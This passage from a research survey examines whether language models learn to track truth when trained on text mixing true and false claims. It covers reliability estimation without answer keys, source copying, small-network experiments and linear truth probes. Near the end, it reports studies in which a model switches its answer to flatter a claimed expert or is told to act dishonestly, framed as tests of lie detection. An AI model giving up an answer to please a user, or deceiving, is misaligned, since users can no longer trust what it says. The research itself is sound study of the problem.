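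To check whether falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of 2,913 articles in which annotators had labelled events by whether they happened. About 2.1% of the mentions with a definite label were "certain-false", which in this kind of labelling means that the article presents the event as not having happened. Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false with probability 0.0009, roughly twice the 0.00044 expected if they were independent. But an accurate report that a strike did not take place counts as certain-false, so the figures show that denials cluster, not that errors do. Even if they did measure errors, clustering this weak would save a predictor only about 0.0003 bits per mention. The hypothesis still seems plausible because people who believe one conspiracy theory often believe several, but this evidence adds little support.

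Ravfogel and colleagues, who also trained small networks on such documents, acknowledge that false claims in real text are not drawn at random. They also treat the answer that usually appears in the training data as the truth about each subject.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate individual clinicians' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their data came from five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, according to Walter and Irwig (1988) in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*.

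In this model, each patient's true rating is a latent variable. Each rater has a table of probabilities, one for each combination of true and reported rating. The key assumption, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), is that the raters' answers are independent of each other given the true rating. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm starts from a guess at the true ratings, perhaps the majority opinion, and estimates each rater's error rates as if the guess were right. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to raters who seem to make fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

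Inferring raters' reliability from their yes/no judgements alone takes at least three raters. The unknowns are two error rates for each rater and the share of cases where the correct answer is yes, which makes 2R + 1 for R raters. Their judgements provide 2ᴿ − 1 independent frequencies. With two raters, there are three frequencies for five unknowns, and a third rater brings both numbers to seven.

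Walter and Irwig applied this to three readers who examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men employed in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the membrane around the lungs. All three readers found nothing in 1,513 of the men and thickening in 34. From the pattern of agreement alone, without anyone having to know which men were ill, the model estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition, and that the second reader missed 36% of true cases while the others missed 24% and 25%. The margins of error on the miss rates are wide.

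A method from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, makes the logic easy to follow by hand. Suppose that three websites answer the same 1,000 yes/no questions. Sites A and B agree on 740 of them, A and C on 660, and B and C on 620. Put each site's accuracy on a scale from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right), by doubling it and subtracting 1, and call the result a. If the errors are independent and equally likely for either answer, then putting the agreement rate of two sites on the same scale gives the product of their a's:

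$$a_A a_B = 0.48, \qquad a_A a_C = 0.32, \qquad a_B a_C = 0.24$$

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves the square of one unknown:

$$a_A = \sqrt{\frac{0.48 \times 0.32}{0.24}} = 0.8$$

So site A is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. As a check, A and B are both right on 72% of questions and both wrong on 2%, which adds up to the 74% agreement we started with.

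A text predictor could reduce its loss by fitting the agreement rates in its training text, though it would not run this calculation explicitly.

### Swapping the labels

A square root can also be negative. If a is −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 for the three sites, the products are the same as before, but A is right only 10% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that three yes/no sources with independent errors always leave exactly two solutions, the true one and the one produced by swapping the labels throughout.

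The ambiguity isn't special to three sources. Let x be all the answers, t the list of true answers (1 for yes and 0 for no) and θ the sources' accuracies. A source with accuracy 0.9 gives the answer "yes" with probability 0.9 if the truth is yes. A source with accuracy 0.1 does the same if the truth is no. Therefore

$$P(x \mid t, \theta) = P(x \mid 1-t,\, 1-\theta)$$

In practice, statisticians avoid this problem by making assumptions about how reliable the sources are. Fu and colleagues assume that the sources are better than chance on average, or that one particular source is known to be. *Embroid* (2023) assumes that every source is better than chance. The algorithm in *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) starts its search from the assumption that most annotators are mostly right, so it tends to reach the solution in which they are. These assumptions are reasonable for radiologists,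 but they come from the statistician, not the data.

A corpus might contain two equally large camps of documents, one answering yes to ten disputed questions and the other answering no to all ten. A predictor that infers the camp from the first answer can predict the remaining nine, which saves one bit on each. It saves the same nine bits whether it treats the first camp as right, treats the second as right, or has no notion of being right. Assuming that sources are better than chance on average doesn't identify the right camp, since average accuracy is exactly 50% whichever camp is right. The network that Andreas trained on the incoherent encyclopaedia was in this position with the A-type and B-type authors.

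The derivation by Ravfogel and colleagues avoids the problem only because its false answers are random. If every false document instead gave the same popular wrong answer to each question, as with Sydney, knowing T would still reduce the prediction loss by H₂(ρ). But at ρ = 0.5, nothing in the documents would show which half was true, so T would record only which camp a document belonged to.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) shows that when half or less of the data is trustworthy, an algorithm may be unable to return one good answer but can return a short list guaranteed to contain one. A very small set of verified data can then be enough to identify the good answer. A text predictor could likewise keep both camps' answers and use whichever the context calls for, but it isn't given a verified set during pre-training. Fact-checking sites come close, but each camp may have its own, and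 either camp can just as easily write that the other is lying.

If one camp is larger, a predictor with no clue about the source should favour that camp's answers, whether or not they are true. With a 60/40 split, it should give the larger camp's answers a probability of 0.6.

### Scattered errors and copied errors

The tie is easier to break when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose two sources are each right only 30% of the time, err independently, and spread their errors evenly over 100 wrong answers. They agree on the true answer 9% of the time and on the same false answer only 0.49% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. On yes/no questions, the same sources would agree on the true answer 9% of the time and on the false one 49% of the time, so their agreement would be a reason to believe the opposite.

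Research on *truth discovery*, which tries to find the correct values when databases or websites conflict, relies on this effect. In the method of Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, each source that gives a value v multiplies the odds in favour of v by a weight that depends on its accuracy A and on the number n of possible wrong values:

$$P(v \text{ is true}) \propto \prod_{S \text{ gives } v} \frac{n A_S}{1 - A_S}$$

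In their example, three sources name three different employers for a researcher called Carey. If the sources are right 97%, 60% and 40% of the time and there are five possible wrong values, their answers get weights of about 162, 7.5 and 3.3. Each of the three values that no source gave gets a weight of 1. The first source's answer has about 92% of the total weight, and that share is its probability. The accuracies are unknown at the start, so the algorithm alternates between estimating them and estimating the facts, much as Dawid and Skene's does.

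The method fails when sources copy from one another. The full example has five sources and five researchers. The first source is right about all five researchers. The third is right about only two, but the fourth copies all of its entries and the fifth copies most of them, so a simple vote gives the wrong answer for three researchers. Judged against that vote, the first source scores two out of five and the third scores five out of five. Giving more weight to sources that agree with such a vote makes the results worse.

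In the example of the three websites, suppose that B copies its answers from C, which is right 70% of the time. A then agrees with each of them on 660 questions, while B and C agree on all 1,000. The square-root formula now gives B and C an accuracy of 100% and gives A only 66%, although A is right 90% of the time. Walter and Irwig warn of a milder version of this problem with the X-ray readers. The second reader may have looked worse than the others only because the first and third made the same mistakes, perhaps through similar training.

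One can sometimes detect such dependence. Four yes/no sources give 15 frequencies and only 9 unknowns, so one can test whether independent errors fit the data, although Walter and Irwig caution that the test may miss real dependence. Dong and colleagues look for shared mistakes, because two careful sources will share many true values but would rarely give the same false one by chance. They tried this on the author lists that 877 online bookshops gave for 1,263 books, and checked 100 of the books against their covers. A simple vote was right for 71% of those 100. Estimating each shop's accuracy raised this to 79%, looking for copying raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. Voting among only the ten most-copied shops gave 58%, so being widely copied did not indicate quality.

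But to recognise shared mistakes, the algorithm must already have some estimate of which claims are false. If copied false claims win the first vote, the algorithm treats them as true and doesn't detect the copying. For this reason, Dong and colleagues check for copying from the first round. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that looking for shared errors also fails when the source being copied is a good one. That failure does less harm, because it mostly inflates confidence in a right answer.

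A text predictor has an advantage over these algorithms because it can use wording as well as claims. Two pages with the same odd phrase probably have a common origin, though paraphrased copies are harder to detect. But training also gives the predictor a reason not to discount copies. Someone looking for the truth should count a press release on a thousand websites once, while the training loss includes all thousand pages, so the predictor has to predict each of them well. Discounting copies lowers its loss only on text that didn't come from the press release. Campaigns that coordinate many outlets deliberately exploit the same weakness.

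### Links to mathematics, code and measurements

Two consistent camps remain tied as long as every relevant document belongs to one of them, but text that bears on the dispute without taking a side can break the tie. Suppose half of a programming forum says that `round(2.5)` gives 3 in current versions of Python, and the other half says it gives 2. The correct answer is 2, because Python rounds a number halfway between two integers to the even one. The forum posts favor neither answer, but the corpus also contains test files and logs whose numbers came from running the code. A predictor that has learned how Python rounds will do better on those files, and the rule it has learned gives the same answer as only one of the camps.

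In the label-swapping formula, we could exchange true and false without changing the likelihood if we also flipped the accuracies. We can't do this with the logs, because the rest of the corpus already fixes how they relate to what the code does. Even a weak link can provide strong evidence if there are many independent measurements. Suppose that each of 100 independent measurements favours the right side of a dispute with probability 0.6 and the wrong side with probability 0.4. If 60 favour one side and 40 the other, the odds in favour of the first are (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. But if all 100 come from one badly calibrated instrument, they provide little more evidence than a single measurement.

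A falsehood is even harder to keep consistent in mathematics. A camp that insists that 17 × 23 is 401, when it is 391, must also explain why adding another 17 gives 418, when everyone else says 17 × 24 is 408. As with a misplaced town on the map, each conflict would need its own correction. The camp could change that product too, and then the next one, but it would soon have to change addition.

A camp's record on claims like these could also help with claims that nobody can check. Suppose that camp A is right on 95% of the checkable questions it writes about and camp B on 60%, that their errors are independent, and that they give opposite answers to another yes/no question. The odds that A is right are then 0.95 × 0.4 to 0.05 × 0.6, which gives a probability of about 93%. Modelling writers and modelling the world support each other here, because a predictor can use facts about the world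 to identify reliable writers and then learn further facts from them.

The inference assumes that reliability carries over from one subject to another, and often it doesn't. The state newspaper whose editor knows that the border town fell, but prints otherwise, may still report football scores accurately. A predictor would need to track reliability by topic and by motive, which requires far more evidence than estimating a single number for each source. Some claims, like the made-up quotation from a dead politician, have no connection to anything checkable. If two equally large groups disagree about such a claim, and their records elsewhere are equally good, labelling either group's version as true predicts every document equally well. Further training on text of the same kind gives no reason to prefer either labelling.

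## Models trained on known mixtures of true and false text

The calculations about reliability describe an ideal predictor, and a trained network may behave differently. Nobody knows exactly which statements in a real corpus are false, so researchers have written artificial corpora and trained small networks on them. The corpora differ mainly in the clues they contain about which statements are false. For example, a line may name its source, or a false statement may follow another false one. In the hardest case, the only clue is whether the errors have a pattern.

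### The truthful-persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2024) introduced the truthful-persona hypothesis in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, building on Andreas's idea that a model infers who is writing. They assume that no source is right about everything, so a model that learned about each source separately would have no general notion of truth. But reliable sources tend to have features in common, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. They propose that a model uses these features to group reliable sources into one persona, infers from a prompt whether that persona is speaking, and answers accordingly. They add that this can work only if the reliable sources in the training text share such features.

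To test this last point, Joshi and colleagues built a small arithmetic dataset in which each line of text names a source and gives an equation. Each operator has two possible meanings, such as addition and subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 could give 5 or 1. They picked one of the two meanings at random and called it true. A reliable source uses the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an unreliable one at most 20%.

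They then trained a four-layer transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, on seven sources and four operators. In the table, ✓ means that a source mostly uses the true meaning of an operator, and ✗ means that it mostly uses the false one. The training text contains no examples of sources D to G using the fourth operator.

| Source | World with a reliable group | World without one |
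|---|---|---|
| A | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✗ ✗ |
| B | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✓ |
| C | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✓ ✗ ✓ |
| D | ✗ ✗ ✗ ? | ✗ ✗ ✗ ? |
| E | ✗ ✗ ✓ ? | ✗ ✗ ✓ ? |
| F | ✗ ✓ ✓ ? | ✗ ✓ ✓ ? |
| G | ✓ ✓ ✓ ? | ✓ ✓ ✓ ? |

In the world with a reliable group, the network predicted that G would use the true meaning of the fourth operator and D the false one. In the other world, there was no such trend, and the network even predicted the false meaning for G, apparently because A, the source most like G, uses the false meaning there.

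Frequency alone can't explain the first result. Two of the three sources that use the fourth operator in that world are reliable, so its true meaning is more common, yet the network predicted the false meaning for D. It had evidently applied each source's record of reliability to a new subject, as we would expect if models represent writers.

Joshi and colleagues chose the "true" meanings at random, so the experiment doesn't show that the network represented truth. In a related test with two reliable and two unreliable sources, a linear probe could predict whether the network's next answer would be true, even for operators that hadn't been used to fit the probe. It predicted this better when there was a reliable group than when there wasn't. But swapping the labels "true" and "false" would still leave two sources of each kind, so the probe detected which group a source belonged to. It could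 even have done this by recognising the source's name, which appears in every line. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a real model would have to infer the source from the text.

An earlier version of the paper (2023) includes an analysis that the published version omits. Just before the network answered, one linear probe could read the true answer from its activations in 92–100% of cases, and another could read the false answer in 79–96%. Both did far better than probes for the answer to an unrelated operation. This held whichever source the line named. The network seems to have computed both answers and then chosen between them by source, as would a model of two narrated worlds, each with its own arithmetic.

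### A truthful persona in a real model

Joshi and colleagues also studied Alpaca, an early assistant based on LLaMA. They gave it the questions from TruthfulQA and recorded its activations at the end of each question, before it began to answer. A linear probe on these activations predicted whether the answer would be truthful with up to about 70% accuracy.

Alpaca answered only about 39% of the questions truthfully, so always predicting an untruthful answer would have been right about 61% of the time. The main score was a weighted F1, which penalises this strategy. The probe scored about 65% on it, compared with about 46% for always predicting "untruthful". So the probe did detect some information about truthfulness, though not very reliably.

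It is less clear what the probe detected. It improved as Alpaca read more of the question, so the information came from the question. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the probe detected style or false presuppositions. A question such as "Why is the COVID vaccine so deadly?" presupposes a falsehood, and a model may answer as if it were true. But the probe may also have detected how hard a question was for Alpaca, which did better on economics than on stereotypes, for example. That difficulty needn't involve a persona.

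Further training gave stronger evidence. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on truthful answers to 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers cut it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the improvement wasn't due to practice at answering questions. Learning that blood type doesn't influence personality can't have taught Alpaca that one day's weather is weak evidence about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general.

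That could be a persona or a habit of saying no, which is often the right answer in TruthfulQA. In a check on a separate set of 83 common misconceptions, training on truthful answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, whereas training on untruthful answers lowered it to 31%. So there is better evidence that a model can learn a general habit of repeating misconceptions than of avoiding them.

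### Truth as a match with memory

Real pages don't always have a named source or a revealing style. Ravfogel and colleagues trained networks on text with neither to test their truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Each document contained only four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome", where Paris and Rome are the answers. In the main experiment, both answers were right in 99% of documents and random in the rest. The only clue to the second answer's reliability was therefore whether the first answer was right.

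They trained a one-layer transformer on batches of 128 documents. Within about 1,000 batches it had memorised the right answers, and it predicted them in false documents too. A linear probe could not separate the true documents from the false ones until about 7,500 batches (roughly a million documents), when they abruptly became separable. At about the same time, the network began to lower the probability of a right answer after a wrong one.

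This order makes sense because a network can't detect that an answer is wrong before it has learned the right one, and detecting the few false documents reduces the training loss very little. The change happened later when 99.9% of the documents were true, and did not happen when all of them were true.

The network depended on *normalisation*, a standard step in transformers that rescales each list of activations to the same overall size. In simplified form, it worked like this:

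1. Training gives a subject and its right answer roughly opposite activations, so that Paris is approximately the negative of France.
2. At the second subject, the network averages the activations of the first subject and the first answer. France and Paris nearly cancel out, but France and Rome leave a remainder.
3. A linear probe can't yet separate the two cases. Each average is the sum of a part from the subject and a part from the answer, so the averages for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris". A probe that gave both true pairs a high score would have to give at least one false pair a high score as well.
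4. Normalisation divides the activations by their overall size. Suppose that they contain a constant part of size 1, the same in every document, and a remainder at right angles to it, of size 0 after a right answer and 2 after a wrong one. Their overall sizes are then 1 and √5, or about 2.24. After the division, the constant part has size 1 in the true document and about 0.45 in the false one, and a linear probe can read off the difference.

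After a wrong answer, the same division also shrinks the signal for the right answer to the second subject. This makes the network's prediction less confident, spreading its probability over more answers, as it should in a document where the answers are random.

So in this experiment, the network memorises the answer that appears most often in the corpus and detects whether a document matches it. If 99% of the documents had given Lyon as the capital of France, the network would have treated Lyon as true and Paris as false.

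The network still learns more than which words follow which, because one wrong answer about France changes its predictions about Italy. It therefore tracks a property of the whole document. That property could equally well be the writer's reliability, since each document in this corpus has only one level of reliability. For the one-world view, the experiment shows how a truth direction could form without truth labels, but not how the network would memorise the right answer if the corpus mostly gave a wrong one.

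### From four tokens to large models

Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases when they trained somewhat larger networks, with two to nine layers, on short factual sentences in English. Each network learned only one kind of fact, so the experiment doesn't show whether a truth direction for birthplaces would also separate true from false statements about languages.

They then tested Llama 3 8B, a model trained on ordinary text, on statements about which language a person speaks. The right answer was 4.55 times less probable when the statement to be completed followed two false statements than when it followed two true ones. To test whether a truth direction played a part, they took the average difference between the model's activations on true and false statements and added a multiple of it to the activations in one layer. This tended to make the right answer more probable, even after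 false statements, so the direction can influence what the model predicts.

However, the drop in probability doesn't favour any one of the four views. A writer who has got two people's languages wrong may well get a third person's wrong, and a story in which people speak unexpected languages will probably continue that way. A sceptic could also say that the model only continued a pattern in the prompt.

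To see whether large models also go through two phases, Ravfogel and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during its training. They placed either true or false statements before a test statement and measured how often the model's top prediction was the right answer. They also fitted a probe to tell whether the preceding statements were true. The probe's score below is the chance that it ranks a true context above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

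| Training step | Right answer comes first | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

In Pythia, memory and the truth signal grew together, without the long gap between them. This may be because a real model's training data keeps introducing new facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no evidence that normalisation produced Pythia's truth signal, which built up gradually over many layers. Their mechanism is therefore one way a truth direction can arise, but Pythia's apparently arose differently.

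*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a less orderly process in Olmo 3. The researchers gave copies of the model saved during training labelled examples of obviously true and false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. The model's ability to tell what is true from what merely sounds true came and went during training, although its results on common benchmarks were stable. Wen and colleagues think that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for limited space in the network.

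But their prompts were ambiguous, because the labels on obvious examples fit both "Is this true?" and "Does this sound true?" A copy of the model that failed the test might still have represented the truth and treated the labels as answers to whether the statements sounded true.

It is also uncertain whether training on ordinary text is enough to make a model track truth in this way. The twofold clustering of "certain-false" events in articles can't settle this, because the annotators judged each event only from the text (Li, Peng and colleagues, *MAVEN-Fact*, 2024). An invented battle that an article reported as fact would count as true.

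### Measuring a preference for truth

Joshi and colleagues gave true and false answers similar difficulty, and Ravfogel and colleagues made all false answers random, so neither of these artificial worlds tests whether the truth is easier to learn than a falsehood. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, varied the pattern of the errors to test the argument that compression favours the truth over scattered errors but not over a consistent falsehood. The latest version of the paper, now called *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, keeps only part of this claim.

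The main corpus contains 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one right and one wrong worked solution, and nothing in the text indicates which is right. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15. A random error might turn the last line into 2x + 11. A *coherent* error follows a false rule that applies to every problem of the same type. If the rule is to leave the last term unchanged when multiplying out a bracket, 3(2x + 5) becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

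Krestnikov first measured how often a network gave the right solution a higher probability than one sampled wrong solution. This pairwise accuracy is misleading when many errors are possible. Suppose a network only reproduces the frequencies in the corpus, with 50% on the right solution and 5% on each of ten errors. It scores 100% without any preference for truth, because the right solution is more probable than any single error.

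The latest version compares the right solution with all the errors that the corpus generator could have made, added together. A network that simply matched the frequencies would give the right solution 50% of this total. Here are both measures for networks trained on random errors:

| Parameters | Pairwise accuracy | Right solution's share against all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72% | 18.6% |
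| 12 million | 84% | 31.6% |
| 26 million | 89% | 44.1% |
| 86 million | 87% | 59.0% |

The low shares at the top mostly reflect small networks' weakness at mathematics, not a preference for falsehood. On a similar corpus without errors, the right solution's share was only 64% for the smallest network, compared with 99.7% for the largest. The 59.0% at 86 million parameters is therefore the most informative result. The share was almost the same, 59.4%, on a second corpus in which each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution. When Krestnikov added four random errors for every right solution, the share was 36%, whereas frequency alone would give 20%.

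The training loss doesn't explain the extra nine points, because an ideal predictor of a half-and-half corpus would assign the right solution a probability of exactly 50%. Calculating the right answer may be easier for a network to learn than reproducing the full range of random errors. Part of the excess could also come from the measure, which leaves out any probability the network assigns to errors the generator never makes.

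In practice, the splitting of errors among different wrong answers may matter more than this small preference. When the networks always chose the most probable next character, the 86-million-parameter network solved 53% of problems after training on random errors and 36% after training on coherent ones. Random errors divide probability among many wrong answers, so the right answer can rank first even if the network gives it no more probability than its share of the training data. This helps anyone who uses such a model, but the view that models record only what people say is enough to explain it.

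### Consistent and predictable errors

The networks showed no preference for right solutions over those that followed the main coherent false rules. On the second corpus, the network with 86 million parameters favoured the right solution in 50.1% of pairs, and the figure stayed close to 50% in networks with up to 3.08 billion parameters. In a test of the smallest network where coherent errors outnumbered right solutions by four to one, it favoured the false solution in 90% of pairs. Pairwise accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one false solution.

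Krestnikov has withdrawn three earlier claims. The first was that correct solutions gain more as the false system gets more complicated. Pairwise accuracy had risen from 47% with one false rule to 88% with ten, but the correct solutions' share against all errors fell from 48% to 39%. More rules allowed more possible errors, so each pair compared the correct solution with a less likely error. The second was that networks favor coherent falsehoods over the truth. Pairwise accuracy for coherent errors had been as low as 43.5%, but only because the false solutions happened to be shorter. The third was that networks of every size favor the truth over random errors, which the table above doesn't support.

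The main result did not hold in another corpus, built differently, where the right answer beat a single false rule with a share of 56–63%, depending on the size of the network. Nobody knows which property of the rule made the difference. If complexity were the reason, more complicated rules should have done even worse, but the right answer's share against them was only 51–53% at 86 million parameters.

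A further experiment tested whether predictability matters. For each problem the corpus could contain various wrong answers, and Krestnikov changed how it picked one. In the easiest version, the last digit of one number in the problem determined which of ten offsets to add to the right answer. Harder versions used the last digits of two or three numbers. In the hardest, the choice depended on all the numbers in the problem, and no network learned the rule. Here are the results for a network with 474 million parameters:

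| What determines the wrong answer | Right answer's share |
|---|---|
| Chance | 54.9% |
| All the numbers, by a rule that no network learned | 54.8% |
| Three digits | 48.8% |
| Two digits | 49.2% |
| One digit | 43.4% |

The right answer thus had an advantage only when the network couldn't predict the error. The difference between chance and one digit was still present in a network with 3.08 billion parameters (56.6% and 43.7%).

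The network still preferred the right answer to the predictable falsehood. Against the corpus's chosen wrong answer, the right answer got 65%. Together, the two figures imply that the network assigned roughly 43% of the total to the right answer, 23% to the chosen wrong answer and 33% to all the other wrong answers. It had therefore learned the rule only in part, and may also have been less confident about the right answer. The problems also differed between the corpora, so the networks may have differed in ability.

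These results count against the strong form of the one-world view, which says that prediction alone favours the truth even over a consistent falsehood. They don't refute the more careful version, which says that prediction favours the truth over a falsehood that conflicts with many other facts, because in most of these corpora a false rule conflicts only with the right solutions to the same type of problem. When Krestnikov added steps that checked an answer against another kind of calculation, pairwise accuracy for coherent errors rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest network and from 51% to about 61% in the 86-million-parameter one. The careful version predicts this rise, but the share against all errors was not measured for this test, so part of the rise may be an artefact.

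In a test closer to ordinary text, Krestnikov took Wikipedia paragraphs and replaced names of people, places and organisations, and other items such as dates, in half of the training text. The replacements were either random or followed one fixed scheme, which might turn France into Japan everywhere. With the fixed scheme, networks preferred the original to the altered paragraph in 46–49% of pairs, so they didn't filter out the consistent falsehood here either. With random replacements the figure was about 70%, but this isn't evidence of a preference for truth. A typical paragraph had eight replacements, each with many possible values, so a network that only matched frequencies would have preferred the original almost every time.

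The networks in this test may also have learned too little to tell a false name from the original. On 25 short passages with a single name, even networks trained on unaltered text assigned only about 70% of the probability to the original name and the rest to the fixed replacement.

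## What truth probes in large models respond to

Researchers have also found truth directions in large models trained on ordinary text, and some hope to build lie detectors from them. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out that a model can base its answer on anything the prompt includes or leaves out, so no prompt can reveal what it "really thinks". A probe reads the model's activations instead, but it may be responding to common opinion, familiarity or what the speaker believes, all of which usually correlate with truth.

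### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a way to find a truth direction without labelling any statement as true or false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France". Exactly one of the two is true, so their probabilities of being true should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this condition by always giving 0.5, so the loss has a second term that penalises indecision. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, write it as follows, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the statement and its negation:

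$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - p_i^+ - p_i^-\right]^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min\{p_i^+, p_i^-\}^2$$

For a single pair, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, and outputs of 1 and 0 give a loss of 0.

But a probe would also have a loss of zero if it picked one member of each pair at random and gave it a 1 and the other a 0. For 20 pairs, there are more than a million ways to pick. In one, every pick is true, and in another, every pick is false, as with the swapped labels in the calculations about reliability. A linear probe can't make most of these choices, because it can use only properties that a weighted sum of activations reveals. But any such property will work if it holds for exactly one member of each pair. If the text mentions a character, Alice, who has an opinion on every question, "Alice would agree" is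 such a property.

Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved a general version of this point. They also showed in experiments that methods that don't use labels miss the truth when something else in the text, such as a character's opinion, stands out more.

### The geometry of truth and its critics

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark wrote simple, uncontroversial statements labeled true or false. They averaged a model's activations over each group and took the difference between the two averages as the truth direction. Probes fitted on one set of statements worked well on their other sets. Moving the activations along the truth direction also made the model more likely to call a false statement true.

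Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) doubted that such probes find beliefs. They tested two earlier kinds of probe, including contrast-consistent search, and found that neither worked reliably on negated statements. They also argued that a probe may pick up anything that correlates with truth in the training data, such as how many people believe a claim. There was already some evidence that probes respond to features other than truth, since the output of one early probe varied with sentence length and word frequency.

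Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offered an explanation for the failures on negation. In their model, the activations for a statement are

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where μ is the average for that kind of statement, τ is +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The difference between true and false is then proportional to t_G + t_P for plain statements and to t_G − t_P for negated ones. A probe fitted on plain statements alone has the direction t_G + t_P. Applied to negated statements, it separates true from false by an amount proportional to

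$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe can't tell true from false among negated statements. If t_P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. Training on both affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves the general direction t_G. Some of the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested failed even with negated statements in their training data, so this doesn't explain every failure.

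Researchers also disagreed about why probes often do better than the model's own answers. Some took the difference as a sign that models lie. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this on two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. On one set of factual claims, GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time when asked directly, while a probe on its activations was right 71.0% of the time. But when the probe and the model differed, usually one of them was unsure. The probe was rarely confidently right where the model was confidently wrong, except on that one set, where the probe also made many errors of its own. The probe also had an unfair advantage, because it had learned from many labelled examples and the model had seen none. After GPT-2 XL was trained on correct answers, its own answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets.

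### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) later tested how far one truth direction generalizes. It used true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics and facts within fiction, such as "Peter Pan can fly". In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes fitted on any one kind worked well on the others.

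The same probes did badly when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. Ying and colleagues first recorded the model's answers to science questions, then asked again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. When the model switched to the expert's answer, probes fitted on the other kinds of truth scored only 0.62 at distinguishing the new answers from honest ones, where guessing would score 0.5. On the base version of the model, they scored 0.74.

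Ying and colleagues call the switched answers lies, but it may be reasonable to change your mind about an integral when someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with you. If the model's estimate of the right answer had changed, the switched answer would not be a lie. A probe fitted on these cases separated them well, but it may have been detecting disagreement with the user.

In a further test, the model was told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the user's instructions. Ying and colleagues labelled the true statements as lies, so a probe for literal truth should score close to 0 and a probe for following the instructions should score close to 1. The factual probes scored near 0.5, so they tracked neither property cleanly.

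Still, a single probe fitted on all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a model has some general truth directions and others that apply to one kind of statement. The model may make little use of the general ones. In a smaller Llama model, moving activations along most of the specific directions slightly favoured correct answers, while moving them along the general direction had the opposite effect.

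### The actual world or common opinion

The results on negation help to rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that truth probes detect common wording. Hardly anyone writes "Paris is not the capital of Italy", so a probe that correctly sorts such sentences is measuring more than how common they are. Plausibility doesn't fully explain the probes' results either. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports directions in models that separate probable events from improbable ones and agree well with people's ratings. But the probes in Ying and colleagues' study could still sort statements about fiction, even though fiction includes implausible things such as a flying boy.

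It is harder to rule out that probes respond to common belief, because nearly everyone would also agree with a true statement like "Paris isn't the capital of Italy." The small networks that Ravfogel and colleagues trained formed a truth direction based on whichever answer was most frequent. The best evidence that larger models differ seems to come from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which reports that claims people believed in a past era have a separate direction, nearly at right angles to the truth direction.

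That angle is weaker evidence than it seems. Ying and colleagues found that truth probes for definitions and for facts about the world were also nearly at right angles, yet a probe fitted on one scored 0.99 on the other. The model's activations vary along fewer than 100 of their 8,192 dimensions, and differences in the remaining dimensions make two probes look unrelated even when they classify statements the same way. Once the researchers corrected for this, the similarity between two probes almost perfectly predicted how well one would work on the other's statements. Errors that are popular today, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, would be a better test of common opinion.

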